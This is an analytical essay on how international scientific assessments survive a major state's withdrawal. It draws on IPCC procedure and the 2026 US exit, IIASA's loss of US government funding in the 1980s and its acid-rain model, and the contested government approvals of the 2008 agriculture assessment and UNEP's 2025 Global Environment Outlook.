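# How international scientific assessments survive the withdrawal of a major state

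## What these assessments are and what a state can take away

An international scientific assessment is a report for governments in which experts from many countries judge the state of knowledge on a question. The experts weigh published research rather than doing their own, and state how sure one can be of the conclusions. The best-known series comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN bodies, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), founded in 1988. The IPCC has 195 member countries and has completed six full assessments, the first in 1990 and the latest in 2023. A younger platform, IPBES, covers biodiversity. The International AI Safety Report and a UN scientific panel now cover artificial intelligence, but the United States government backs neither.

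All of these bodies depend on governments to fund them, provide people and consider their findings. A state withdraws when it ends its funding, its participation or its membership. It can end one and keep the others, so the word "withdrew" alone is ambiguous.

### From mandate to publication

Other bodies have copied the IPCC's procedure. Inger Andersen, the head of UNEP, said so at the panel's March 2026 session in Bangkok, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026).

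An assessment starts with a mandate. Under its principles (2013), the IPCC must assess what is known about the risk of human-induced climate change, its impacts and the options for limiting it or adapting to it, and its reports should stay neutral on policy. The plenary, where all member governments meet, makes the major decisions. Before each report, experts draft an outline at a scoping meeting. The plenary then decides whether to produce the report and sets its scope, schedule and budget. Governments already fight at this stage. *Governmental Approval*, a scholarly chapter on the states' role in the IPCC, describes objections to the mere mention of "fossil fuel", which it attributes partly to oil producers that wanted attention directed elsewhere.

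Governments can propose authors but do not appoint them. Under the IPCC's (2013) amended procedures for preparing reports, experts are nominated by governments, observer organisations and the bureau of each working group, meaning the elected officers who run one of the panel's three volumes. The bureau then chooses among the experts, and it may pick some whom no government nominated. It has to balance scientific views, regions and gender, and include both newcomers and veterans. However, a paper that the secretariat of the IPCC (2026) prepared for Bangkok lists as unclear whether each working group's bureau or the bureau of the whole panel is responsible for appointing authors.

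The authors write a first draft, and outside experts normally get eight weeks to comment on it. A second draft goes to experts and governments at the same time, and each government returns a single set of comments. When scientists disagree and both sides have serious support, the authors must describe each view and the arguments for it.

Then governments deal with the text itself, and here the IPCC distinguishes three grades of consent:

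- **Approval** means that governments have discussed and agreed the text line by line. It applies to the summary for policymakers, the short version that most officials will read.
- **Adoption** proceeds section by section. It applies mainly to the longer part of the synthesis report, which pulls the three volumes together.
- **Acceptance** means that governments have not gone through the lines but agree that the whole is comprehensive, objective and balanced. The long scientific chapters get this treatment, and their cover has to carry the words "not approved in detail".

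The lead authors remain responsible for their chapters, but they may still change an accepted chapter to make it consistent with the summary that governments approved. The panel then publishes the report and also posts the earlier drafts, the review comments and the authors' replies.

Line-by-line approval is slow. The procedures allow five to seven working days for the synthesis report, which has a summary of five to ten pages and a longer text of 30 to 50. Governments put up with this because the approved sentences matter afterwards. *Politics of Approval*, another scholarly chapter, traces their use in ministers' speeches, press coverage and UN documents, where they shape negotiations.

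The panel decides by consensus, which in practice means that no government objects. The written rule is less strict. Under Principle 10, members should use "all best endeavours" to agree. If they cannot, the panel settles disputes over procedure under WMO's regulations, and for reports it explains the differing views and, on request, records them. In slides put online by the scientists' network ENSSER (2025), IPCC chair Jim Skea gave this principle the heading "consensus may not always be possible". In plenary, a few objections can still stop a decision. At Bangkok, governments could not agree on the official reports of their previous three sessions, and India argued that under consensus the number of countries speaking for or against a position makes no difference.

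A state that stays away gives up this power to block, so some observers think its absence does less harm than a hostile delegation would. Jake Schmidt of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, made this argument about the UN climate talks in Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* (2026). Sue Biniaz, a former US climate negotiator, pointed out in the same article that the United States had often brokered deals between other countries, and that agreement might be harder without it. The effect of a state's absence may therefore differ from meeting to meeting.

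### What a state can withhold

| What the state stops giving | Steps the loss touches |
|---|---|
| Cash | Nearly all, through meetings, travel and the secretariat |
| In-kind support (staff, offices, hosting) | Drafting and the handling of reviews |
| Nominations | Scoping and the choice of authors |
| Its seat in the plenary | Mandate, outline, schedule, budget, approval |
| Data | Drafting |
| Endorsement of the text | Approval |
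| Use of the findings at home | None before publication |

When a state withdraws its money, much depends on whether its contributions were assessed or voluntary. An assessed contribution is a due that a member state owes under a fixed scale. After the American announcement of January 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that such dues to the UN's regular and peacekeeping budgets "are a legal obligation under the UN Charter", as IISD (2026), a sustainable-development institute, reported. A voluntary contribution is whatever a state chooses to give, and this is how member governments fund the IPCC. The financial procedures that the IPCC (2011) revised in Kampala contain a draft clause for a scale modelled on the UN's, with no country giving more than 25 percent of the total. The panel put off the decision and left the clause in brackets, and the scale would only have been "indicative"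 anyway. A state can therefore stop paying the IPCC without breaking any rule, even if, like the United States, it has supplied about 30 percent of all voluntary contributions in the panel's history.

If the trust fund, which holds the contributions, contains less than the approved budget, the same procedures let the panel's secretary cut spending to match. WMO covers the secretary's post and the office space in any case, so lost money will shrink the programme well before it closes the office. Rich countries usually pay for their own authors' travel, while the IPCC pays for authors from developing countries. When the United States stops contributing, the scientists who miss meetings may well be from developing countries such as Kenya.

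In-kind support is harder to replace than cash, which any government can provide. Each working group relies on a technical support unit, usually funded by one country, to manage the writing of its report. In 2025 the US space agency NASA ended the contract for the unit supporting the report on cutting emissions. When a country withdraws this kind of support, someone has to find trained staff in the middle of an assessment cycle.

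Nominations give a state less power than they seem to, because the bureaux can take names from elsewhere. American scientists joined the current author teams this way, although their government had nominated nobody.

The loss of a state's data is easy to overlook. The United States did not report its national emissions in 2025, in breach of its duties under the UN climate treaty. Robbie Andrew of CICERO, a Norwegian climate institute, told Carbon Brief that outside groups can "get pretty close" to the official figures for carbon dioxide, as long as the country keeps publishing its energy statistics. Emissions from farming and land use, and emissions of other greenhouse gases, are much harder to estimate from outside.

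That leaves endorsement and use, which people often confuse. A government that has argued over every line of a summary will find it awkward to disown the text later, a difficulty it avoids by staying away. But endorsement doesn't guarantee use. A state can attend every plenary and then ignore the result, and its cities, courts and companies may keep reading the reports after it leaves.

### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

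The standard explanation of why people use assessments comes from David Cash, William Clark, Ronald Mitchell and their colleagues. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) argues that information must be credible, salient and legitimate to influence decision-makers. Information is credible if users find it scientifically plausible and technically adequate. It is salient if it bears on a choice they face and arrives in time. It is legitimate if they regard the process behind it as unbiased and fair, with the right people and concerns included.

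Their evidence came from water management, farm research, El Niño forecasting and fisheries. In those fields, they found that an effort tends to fail if it falls below a threshold on any one attribute, however well it does on the other two. They say that these thresholds vary from issue to issue, but not where they lie.

Governments can ignore a sound scientific assessment even when no major state has withdrawn, as happened with the Global Biodiversity Assessment of 1995. According to *From Science to Policy* (Cash and Clark 2001), it ran to more than 1,000 pages and involved over 1,500 scientists. Its intended readers, the governments in the UN biodiversity convention, had little interest in the questions it addressed and largely ignored it. The early IPCC had a different weakness. Delegates from developing countries questioned its legitimacy, rather than the quality of its science, because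 so few of their own scientists took part.

Cash and colleagues stress that all three attributes are judgements, and that different audiences judge differently. A state's exit can therefore damage one attribute and spare the others. Suppose a government leaves but its scientists stay on as authors. The literature and the review are unchanged, so other readers have little reason to find the report less credible. Legitimacy may drop sharply among the departing government's officials, who can now say they had no part in the text, but hold steady elsewhere. If the loss of funding prevents African or Asian authors from travelling, however, legitimacy also falls among governments that never considered leaving. Salience suffers when nobody is left to press for the departed state's questions at the outline stage, or when the dispute delays the report.

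Withdrawal can also damage an assessment's credibility. Non-experts seldom check the science, so they judge it by who took part and which institutions stood behind it. Clark, Mitchell and co-authors, whom the 2002 paper quotes, add that opponents of an assessment's implications will play up uncertainty and disagreement to cast doubt on it. A government can do that more freely after it withdraws. All of this extends the framework of Cash and colleagues to withdrawals, which they did not study.

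### Four tests

Four simple tests can be checked against a budget or a list of authors, unlike the framework, which is too abstract. They apply to any case of withdrawal.

1. **Is the work paid for?** The evidence is in the accounts: income against spending, who filled the gap, and for how long.
2. **Who writes it?** Credibility rests largely on this. What counts is whether experts from the departed state still take part, and who pays their way.
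3. **Who accepts it as fair?** This is legitimacy, and the answer has to name an audience. A text that 190 governments approve may still mean nothing to the one that left.
4. **Who uses it?** Laws, negotiations, standards and court rulings that draw on the findings are the best sign of salience.

An assessment body can exist without passing these tests. It can keep a secretariat and hold meetings yet fail at its job, which is to deliver sound reports in time for the people who need them. In March 2026, 106 IPCC member countries met in Bangkok, and the panel had already selected all the authors for its seventh assessment. But governments had still not agreed on when the three main volumes should appear, and the trust fund was paying out more than it took in.

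The missing timeline also shows how easy it is to blame a withdrawal for too much. Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history* counts the failed talks in Lima in October 2025 as the fourth failure in a row. The first two came in 2024, while the United States was still attending.

### The memorandum of 7 January 2026

On 7 January 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations. The Federal Register (2026) published the order as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*. The order resulted from a review Trump commissioned in February 2025, and it lists 35 non-UN and 31 UN bodies. The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the treaty under which governments negotiate on climate, is on the UN list. The IPCC and IPBES are on the non-UN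 list, although the IPCC describes itself as a UN body.

The memorandum gives one reason, that membership is "contrary to the interests of the United States". The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) argues that many of the bodies promote "radical climate policies, global governance, and ideological programs" at odds with American sovereignty and economic strength, and that taxpayers have spent billions on them "with little return". In a statement carried by Michigan Public (2026), Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the institutions "redundant in their scope, mismanaged, unnecessary, wasteful, poorly run" and said that others with their own agendas had captured them. The Jerusalem Post quoted another passage, in which he listed "climate orthodoxy" among the causes that such organisations serve.

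These reasons were given for leaving 66 bodies as a group, including a cotton committee and an anti-piracy agreement, and none singles out the IPCC. Most are complaints about fairness and usefulness, that the process belongs to other people and yields nothing for the money. The phrase "climate orthodoxy" is closer to an accusation against the science. Gelles and Friedman (2026) recall in *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks* that Trump has gone further elsewhere, calling global warming the "greatest con job ever perpetrated on the world".

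For UN entities, the memorandum defines withdrawal as "ceasing participation in or funding to those entities to the extent permitted by law". That wording suits a UN department, which has no membership for a state to give up. Withdrawing from a treaty such as the UNFCCC is a formal process, and Article 25 requires written notice at least a year in advance. *United States of America: Withdrawal* (United Nations, 2026) gives 27 February 2026 as the date of the American notification and 27 February 2027 as the date the withdrawal takes effect. Until then the United States remains a party, though it sent no delegation to the climate summit in Turkey in November 2026.

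The Senate consented to the convention in 1992, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether a president can withdraw from such a treaty unilaterally. Biniaz told Carbon Brief that the mainstream view is that a president can. Rejoining would take effect 90 days after the United States submitted the paperwork. The experts Carbon Brief consulted were split on whether it would also require a new two-thirds vote in the Senate.

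The IPCC has no treaty and no exit procedure. The day after the announcement, it replied that participation is voluntary and open to every member of the UN or WMO, "with or without a formal announcement". A state leaves by no longer attending, paying or making nominations, and the United States had been doing that for almost a year. It kept its delegation away from the plenary in Hangzhou, China, in February 2025, the first it had missed since 1988. Scientists called this a de facto withdrawal, according to E&E News' *The IPCC said humans cause climate change*. Because there was no formal act of leaving to reverse, a later administration could return simply by sending a delegation to the next plenary.

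## The Vienna systems-analysis institute after the US government stopped paying in the early 1980s

The US government has withdrawn from an international scientific body before. At the end of 1982, it stopped supporting the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research institute near Vienna where scientists from both sides of the Cold War worked on civilian problems such as energy, food and pollution. Systems analysis means modelling a large, complex problem as a whole, usually with mathematics and a computer. The institute still operates and has had an American member throughout.

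### Members that were not governments

President Lyndon Johnson proposed the institute in 1966 as one of several "bridge-building" gestures towards the Soviet bloc. Germany was the main obstacle. As Brooks and McDonald (1997) explain, the American and West German governments would not fund an institute with East Germany as a member, while the Soviet Union wanted East Germany treated as an equal. The negotiators resolved this by making scientific organisations the members instead of states. The US member was the National Academy of Sciences, the Soviet member was the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and each Germany had its own member organisation, so neither German state had to recognise the other. Twelve such organisations founded IIASA in October 1972.

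Governments still supplied most of the money. *Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide* (McDonald, 1998), a history by a member of IIASA's staff, reports that when IIASA was founded, the American and Soviet members each owed a third of the dues and the other ten members shared the rest. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the US government's agency for funding research, supplied the American share.

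The US government paid, but the academy held the seat, so the seat would remain if the government stopped paying. Another American organisation could then take it over, although nobody had designed the arrangement with that in mind.

### The government leaves

In 1981 the Reagan administration proposed halving the budget of the National Science Foundation's (NSF) international division, and the division decided to drop IIASA, citing other priorities, too little in return from the Soviets, and poor research. In a memo to the secretary of state dated 7 October, *U.S. Withdrawal from IIASA* (1981), the NSF's director mentioned only tight budgets and other priorities. Congress restored the money for 1982. The administration removed it again for 1983 and added national security to the reasons for withdrawing. Congress rejected the first three reasons but left the judgement on security to the president,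 although a House committee doubted that anyone had fully weighed the evidence.

At least one incident lay behind the security charge. In 1981 a British magazine accused IIASA's Soviet secretary, Arkady Belozerov, of involvement in spying on North Sea oil exploration. He denied it, resigned immediately and went home. How much more there was to the charge is still disputed. Some people McDonald cites thought the classified record fully justified the withdrawal, while others called that record an embarrassment to American intelligence. Meadows (1987), a scientist who had worked with colleagues at the institute, found the charge laughable because all the work was open and the computers were antiquated.

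The White House settled the matter on 20 March 1982. In a letter to the Austrian chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, held in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *International Institute for Applied System Analysis* (1986), Reagan cited limited funds, one-sided exchanges of technology, the espionage case and Soviet-backed oppression in Poland. The administration's case was mostly about fairness and value for money, as in the memorandum of January 2026, but it also involved Cold War disputes. Apart from the earlier complaint about quality, it had little to do with the science.

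On the same day, Reagan's science adviser suggested that the National Academy of Sciences give notice that it would leave the institute. The Academy's president had just written to the White House that the Academy had reviewed the classified documents and believed it should stay. Although the Academy was non-governmental, it gave notice anyway and left at the end of the year.

### A second academy takes the seat

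IIASA's American supporters began organising before the final decision, forming a planning group in December 1981 that included two former directors and several other former staff. At first they tried to reverse the cut. From April 1982 they looked for another American organisation to take the seat and for private money to pay the dues. The administration and the National Academy of Sciences said they would neither help nor interfere.

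Howard Raiffa, IIASA's first director, approached the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a learned society in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Its council agreed over the summer. The two academies and IIASA passed matching resolutions, and the American Academy took over the membership on 1 January 1983.

For that first year the American Academy raised $1.15 million from private foundations and companies, 57 percent of what it owed. The Mellon Foundation's *American Academy of Arts and Sciences* (1983) records one of the smaller gifts, $20,000 for Americans to attend a summer programme for young scientists. The Soviet member paid $1.92 million, the same as in 1982.

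These sums imply that the United States owed about $2 million in dues and left a shortfall of almost $900,000. If the American share was still a third of all dues, IIASA lost about a seventh of its dues income in 1983. The fraction was probably a little lower, because five more members had joined during the 1970s. Meadows puts the cancelled American contribution at $2.3 million. She may have been using a later year's figure, since annual increases for inflation would have brought the dues to roughly that level by 1986.

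Britain's Royal Society also withdrew, the only other member to do so formally at the time. It cited the American government's departure and a "lack of intellectual merit" in the research plan. It later took back the second reason but never rejoined. Meadows writes that Reagan talked Margaret Thatcher into ending British participation. McDonald does not mention this and says the Royal Society had long complained about how little IIASA published in specialist journals, but both explanations could be true.

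Britain, under the same rules, also tried to replace government funding with private money. The Fellowship of Engineering agreed to take over the seat if it could raise the money, but it could not, and British membership ended. McDonald attributes the American success to large private foundations with matching interests, and notes that no other IIASA member survived a complete loss of government funding by raising private money.

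The Soviet Union nearly left as well. Officials in Moscow asked why they should pay when Washington did not, and in 1982 the leadership decided to pull out. Jermen Gvishiani, who had negotiated IIASA's founding for the Soviet side, got party secretaries to lobby his new boss, who persuaded Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, to support staying. The institute probably could not have survived both losses. The Soviet member kept paying its 1982 amount but refused the increases for inflation. By 1987 the American member was paying about half its dues, most Eastern European members had cut their hard-currency payments in proportion, and the council revised the dues scale to match what members were actually paying.

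The recorded cuts were modest. According to Brooks and McDonald, IIASA's research budget grew steadily until 1982, then shrank slightly. A programme that channelled donations from American companies into industrial research closed, although several of those companies later helped pay for the American membership. A research area on human settlements also ended in 1982, but IIASA described this at the time as the completion of its migration study, so the closure may have been unrelated to the loss of US funding.

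### Public money comes back

The US government took about ten years to return in full. In 1984 the secretary of state, George Shultz, allowed government support for individual projects if each passed a review. Congress set aside $500,000 for 1986. Papers in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library show that the State Department was willing to allow the grant if the NSF guarded against Soviet misuse. Intelligence reviewers worried that Soviet scientists might gain access to supercomputers and that some of the modelling might have military uses. In March 1987, a year and a half after the American Academy had applied, the National Security Council rejected the grant.

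Later applications were more successful, and the NSF paid $455,000 in the 1987 fiscal year, $550,000 in 1988 and $845,000 in 1989, but each application took more than a year to clear. The other members were envious because they too wanted to pay less and choose their favourite projects.

In 1989 the American Academy told the government that it would leave IIASA unless full support resumed by the end of the year. On 28 December the science adviser to President George H. W. Bush phoned to say that Bush wanted the United States to take part. The Cold War was ending, and the officials who used to argue against IIASA at meetings had stopped coming. Bush's government had also just resisted targets for greenhouse gases at an international conference, arguing that nobody knew enough about the economic consequences, and it now wanted research on them that IIASA could do.

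The United States attached conditions to the money. The National Science Foundation later described a presidential determination of December 1989 that IIASA's research should turn towards American concerns, above all global environmental change. IIASA's council adopted a similar plan in June 1991, which McDonald says also suited the other members. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *International Institute of Applied Systems Analysis* dates the return of full government funding to 1992. The National Academies took back the seat in 2003, two decades after giving it up.

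### The acid-rain model

The best evidence that governments still used IIASA's work is RAINS (Regional Acidification Information and Simulation), a computer model of acid rain that the institute began building in 1983, the first year without US government funding.

Acid rain forms when clouds absorb sulphur dioxide and other pollutants from power stations, traffic and farms. Wind carries the pollution across borders, so no country can solve the problem alone. A UN convention on air pollution entered into force in March 1983, and its members had to work out how much each should cut its emissions.

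RAINS started from each government's official energy projections and calculated how much sulphur the country would emit and what reductions would cost. It then estimated where the sulphur would come down, on a grid of squares 150 kilometres wide, and how it would affect soils, lakes, groundwater and trees. A user could pick a policy and see its consequences. Alcamo, Amann and colleagues explain in *Acidification in Europe* that the model could also start from an environmental target and find the best distribution of cuts across the continent. Officials from European and North American ministries examined RAINS at meetings in 1984 and 1986, and IIASA added other pollutants at their request.

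Governments agreed on a first step in 1985 without an integrated model, according to *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe*. The deal required the same 30 percent cut from all of them. Equal cuts waste money wherever the soil can neutralise the acid or reductions are expensive. In one calculation with RAINS, Europe could lower the peak sulphur fallout in its central region by about 40 percent at no extra cost by spending the money where it did the most good.

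In 1989 a task force under the convention recommended that governments use RAINS. Three years later negotiators asked IIASA to run a set of scenarios. In one, the share of ecosystems receiving more sulphur than they could tolerate in the long run fell from 30 percent to 7 percent. Hordijk and Amann (2007), in *How Science and Policy Combined to Combat Air Pollution Problems*, report that this scenario, slightly altered, became the basis of the Second Sulphur Protocol, which European governments signed in Oslo in 1994. They estimate that it saved several billion euros a year compared with the equal cuts of 60 percent that negotiators had first considered. IIASA later became the convention's official modelling centre.

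The American government was paying again by the time of the Oslo talks, so the protocol is weak evidence of how IIASA coped without that money. The 1989 recommendation is better evidence. It came while private donors and project grants were still paying for the American seat, and it endorsed a model that IIASA had built entirely during the years without US government funding.

Most of these accounts come from insiders. Hordijk led the acid-rain project, Amann led its later development, and Brooks chaired the American committee for IIASA. Still, Brooks and McDonald criticize the RAINS model. It took energy saving and fuel changes from governments' own projections and did not test them as ways of cutting pollution, which they consider a serious limitation. They also quote Wettestad, a scholar of the treaty, who doubted that most of the later fall in emissions had anything to do with international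 rules. Negotiators clearly used the model, but it is much less certain that it made Europe's air cleaner.

Hordijk and Amann think governments trusted the results because the researchers came from many countries and both East and West paid for the institute. If they are right, the American Academy's rescue mattered for more than the $1.15 million. Without an American member, and with the Soviet Union as by far the largest contributor, IIASA might have found it harder to convince Western ministries that its numbers were neutral.

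### How far the case carries

IIASA had advantages that few bodies can count on. The Soviet Union had been paying as much as the United States and, though it nearly left, it stayed. The institute's Cold War purpose also gave influential people in both blocs a reason to defend it. The funding gap was small enough for foundations to fill much of it, but the American Academy still never raised the full dues and was ready to give up after seven years.

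Unlike an assessment body, IIASA carries out its own research. Its RAINS model covered Europe, so it did not calculate emissions or costs for the United States, whose government had withdrawn. An assessment of a global problem cannot leave out a major state so easily.

The biggest difference between IIASA and the IPCC is that no government had to approve IIASA's findings. Eastern bloc and Japanese members had wanted their national organisations to clear publications in advance, but they settled for a printed disclaimer that the views were the authors' own. A second academy could therefore do everything the first had done. The IPCC's members are governments, so an alliance of American universities can nominate authors but cannot take the American seat in the plenary.

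## Two reports that governments would not approve: agriculture in 2008 and the environment in 2025

IIASA could publish without government approval. When an assessment needs that approval, a state that dislikes the findings can withhold it at the final plenary, after donors have paid for the work and the authors have finished it. Governments withheld approval from a global assessment of agriculture in 2008 and from the UN Environment Programme's report on the state of the environment in 2025.

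The United States objected to both reports. The agriculture report came out with a summary that 58 governments had approved and an annex of objections, while the environment report came out without an approved summary. Robert Watson, a British scientist and former chair of the IPCC, directed the agriculture assessment and co-chaired the environment report.

### Companies and campaigners on one board

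The International Assessment of Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology for Development (IAASTD) grew out of the dispute over genetically modified (GM) crops. The World Bank had been discussing the science of these crops with companies and campaign groups. In August 2002 it joined the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) in asking whether the world needed an assessment. IAASTD's *Global Summary for Decision Makers* describes eleven consultations in 2003 with more than 800 participants. By the time governments endorsed the plan in Nairobi in September 2004, its scope had widened to how farming knowledge of every kind could help with hunger, poverty, health and the environment.

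Seven international bodies sponsored the agriculture assessment: the World Bank, the FAO, UNEP, the UN's development, education and health agencies, and the Global Environment Facility, which funds environmental projects. *Global Engagements with Global Assessments* (Scoones, 2008) puts the budget at more than $15 million. The donors included Australia, Canada and the United States, the three governments that later withheld full approval.

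An unusual board, called the bureau, oversaw the assessment. Governments held half of its 60 seats. Companies, campaign groups and farm producers had six each, consumer groups had four, and research and international institutions had eight. Syngenta, which sells GM seed, and Unilever sat on it with Greenpeace and the Pesticide Action Network. The bureau chose about 400 authors from people these groups had nominated. The founders hoped that everyone with a stake in farming would then feel that they owned the findings. However, only governments could approve the summaries.

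One of the assessment's two co-chairs told Scoones that at first "no one trusted anyone else" on the board, and that one participant "kept walking out".

### Why the companies left

Scoones, a development researcher at the University of Sussex, studied the assessment through interviews and documents covering its five years. Many of the disputes he describes were about what should count as evidence.

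One dispute concerned scenarios of farming in 2050. Modellers from the International Food Policy Research Institute wanted to build the scenarios with their established economic models, which they regarded as objective and well tested. Campaigners and many of the African authors objected that the models' assumptions ruled out alternatives before anyone had discussed them, and that only a few specialists could follow the calculations. The critics won, and the scenario exercise disappeared from the final chapter outlines, although some simple projections survived. Scoones remarks that the most powerful participants probably had not wanted this outcome.

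The dispute over GM crops lasted longer. Campaign groups had joined the assessment fearing it would be a front for the crops' backers, but in the end the text disappointed the backers because it neither endorsed nor rejected the crops. It favoured biotechnology research on "local priorities identified through participatory and transparent processes". A draft of the African summary warned that company patents could limit what farmers and scientists in poor countries were able to use.

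The biotechnology companies withdrew in late 2007, a few months before the final plenary. Their trade association, CropLife International, blamed the "inability of its members to get industry perspectives reflected in the draft reports". Deborah Keith, a Syngenta scientist, wrote in New Scientist that the draft showed "blatant disregard for the benefits of existing technologies" and that social science had replaced scientific analysis.

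Scoones calls Keith's appeal to scientific facts naive and reports that some writing teams had put up with months of stalling. He also points out that the field evidence for new GM crops was weak, so much of the case for them rested on their promise. But the companies' complaint was similar to the one campaigners had made about the economic models, since each side believed that the wrong kind of evidence was given too much weight.

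Scoones argues that the late walkout allowed some governments to pull back too and support their industries. Many campaigners also thought that the governments that withheld approval in 2008 were protecting GM crops. The written objections fit that explanation, but they also cover many other issues.

### The Johannesburg plenary

Governments met in Johannesburg from 7 to 11 April 2008. According to the published list, 58 approved the global summary, including China, India, Brazil, France and the United Kingdom. (Scoones counts 57, perhaps because Britain signed up late.) Australia, Canada and the United States "did not fully approve" it. IAASTD's *Statement by Governments on Synthesis Report* shows that they also declined to fully accept the shorter report combining the volumes.

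Australia, Canada and the United States joined the other governments in a statement that called the reports "a valuable and important contribution". The United States praised the authors' "tireless efforts" but had "specific and substantive concerns in each of the reports" and could not give "unqualified endorsement". Australia could not agree with every assertion and option in the reports. Canada wanted "more substantial, balanced and objective analysis" on a number of points.

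The annex records objections to particular passages. On biotechnology, the United States wrote that two of the key findings did not reflect the use and range of new technologies in a balanced way. In another passage, the United States and Australia wanted to insert the words "the safety in" before "GMOs". On trade, Australia complained twice that claims about trade and domestic policy needed more objective analysis. Twelve governments, including the United States and Cuba, declared that certain paragraphs must not affect any government's position in international negotiations, presumably with world trade talks in mind.

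Of the 23 governments with entries in this annex, 20 had approved the summary. Brazil, Cuba, Ethiopia and two others complained that the summary left out two charts from the full report, one of which showed the poorest countries losing income under every scenario for the Doha round of trade talks. Nine African governments wanted more about investment in new technology for developing countries. Kyrgyzstan objected to a mention of GM crops, and Cameroon to strategies that would raise farm prices. A government could therefore accept the document as a whole and still record its disagreement. The United States, Canada and Australia used the same annex to withhold full approval.

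The governments that took no position have attracted less notice. Of the about 110 that had taken part in the assessment at some stage, roughly 49 neither approved the summary nor entered a reservation. They include South Africa, where the plenary took place, as well as Germany and Japan. Some may have lacked the staff for another week of talks, but their number may be a worse sign for the assessment than the three reservations.

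### Failure or slow influence

IAASTD arguably failed by its own standard. Its organisers wanted a global consensus on where to invest in agricultural science, and they could hardly claim one without the United States, Canada and Australia, all large farm exporters, or the companies that develop much of the technology. One person Scoones interviewed dismissed the result as a "lowest common denominator consensus – a 24 hour wonder".

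Scoones mostly criticises the assessment's design. The rules treated expertise as neutral and assumed that peer review would settle disagreements. Authors could put a dissenting view in a footnote or a text box, but no procedure required them to discuss the values and assumptions behind a dispute. Some disputes turned into personal attacks. Participation also had limits. Ordinary farmers hardly took part, about half the authors of the global report came from Europe or North America, and nobody from Asia sat on the team that drafted the global summary. Scoones wants assessments to negotiate openly over politics and values from the start. That might have made the argument over GM crops more honest, but it is hard to see how it would have kept Syngenta involved.

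The case that the assessment had a slow influence rests on different readers. Marcia Ishii-Eiteman of the Pesticide Action Network had hoped during the drafting that it would become "an important advocacy tool" for campaigns. Campaigners celebrated in Johannesburg, and newspapers in several countries reported that farming had to change. A reviewer with long experience of agricultural research told Scoones that the great achievement was to get social science taken seriously. Four years later, *The Politics of International Assessments* (Feldman and Biggs, 2012) examined the assessment's place in continuing debates on food security, poverty and social equity.

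This is fairly good evidence that campaigners and scholars kept reading the report. It doesn't show that ministries or donors changed what they funded, which was the purpose of the assessment. If spending didn't change, the three reservations can't be the only reason. IAASTD gave governments unranked options instead of recommendations, so even a minister who approved the whole report would have had no obvious next step.

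### The Global Environment Outlook in Nairobi

UNEP has published its Global Environment Outlook since 1997. AFP's *Fight over fossil fuels nixes key text of UN environment report* (2025) reports that each edition before the seventh, GEO-7, came with a summary that governments negotiated line by line. Governments requested GEO-7 in March 2022 through the UN Environment Assembly, in which all 193 UN members sit. UNEP's *An Ambitious Roadmap to a Green and Prosperous Future* counts 287 experts from 82 countries and more than 800 reviewers. Governments commented on drafts of the summary in two rounds before meeting in Nairobi on 27 October 2025 to approve it.

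The 2025 environment report called for a transformation of the world's energy, food, waste and financial systems. Watson told reporters that for energy this meant eliminating fossil fuel use over the coming decades.

The five days of talks ended without agreement. According to minutes seen by AFP, Saudi Arabia and the United States opposed references to phasing out fossil fuels. Other countries objected to passages on gender, conflict and environmentally harmful subsidies. Reports differ on which countries these were. Kapital FM, a Nigerian station that carried a BBC story, names Russia, and e-mc2.gr's *U.S., Other Petrostates ‘Hijack the Process’, Derail Consensus on UN Environment Report* adds Iran. One Stop ESG, a less established outlet, also lists Turkey and Argentina. Saudi Arabia, Iran and Turkey had all approved the agriculture summary in 2008.

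Watson told the BBC that the United States had decided not to attend the meeting, then joined by teleconference at the very end to say that it could not agree with most of the report. Inger Andersen, the head of UNEP, told AFP that the Americans were "quite quiet and only spoke at the very end".

Watson said that a small number of countries had "basically just hijacked the process". Britain, speaking also for 28 other countries, complained of "diversion attempts". Andersen regretted the result but defended governments' right to dissent, saying, "That is what makes the United Nations the United Nations". She hoped the outcome would not set a precedent.

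Other delegations besides the United States objected to the summary, over fossil fuels and several other subjects, and the talks might well have failed even if the Americans had never dialled in. The scientists also contributed to the deadlock because, according to e-mc2.gr, they were unwilling to change their findings to get an agreement. They preferred to have no summary, which was reasonable because one that avoided fossil fuels would have misrepresented the report behind it.

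The objectors explained themselves less fully in public. At the assembly in December, Iran maintained its reservations about GEO-7 and stressed national considerations. The United States mainly criticized the UN. Nation's *Washington breaks with UNEA-7, says assembly has strayed from core mandate* quotes the delegation's complaint about "bloated, ideological multilateralism" and its decision "to step back from negotiations" on every text before the assembly. Third World Network reported that the United States had refused to affirm the Paris climate agreement or the UN's development goals during earlier talks on the ministerial declaration. Neither country disputed a particular finding in these statements, whereas the United States had done so in its entries in the 2008 annex.

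The objectors could have made a better case by pointing out that governments had asked GEO-7 to assess solutions and guide policymakers on practical steps. Summarizing such guidance comes much closer to telling a state what to do than summarizing temperature records does. An oil exporter that approves a sentence about phasing out fossil fuels can expect other countries to quote it in the next negotiation. This may justify a reservation about the sentence, but it does not explain why other governments should have had no summary at all.

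### Publication without an approved summary

UNEP launched GEO-7 on 9 December 2025, during the assembly. SDG Knowledge Hub lists an executive summary and a set of key messages alongside the 1,240-page report, so officials had short versions to read, but their governments had not agreed to the text of either.

The report had the same authors, evidence and review as it would have had if the plenary had succeeded, and Andersen insisted that its integrity was beyond question. In Cash and colleagues' terms, its credibility was intact, but the failure damaged its legitimacy among governments, or at least their willingness to be bound by it.

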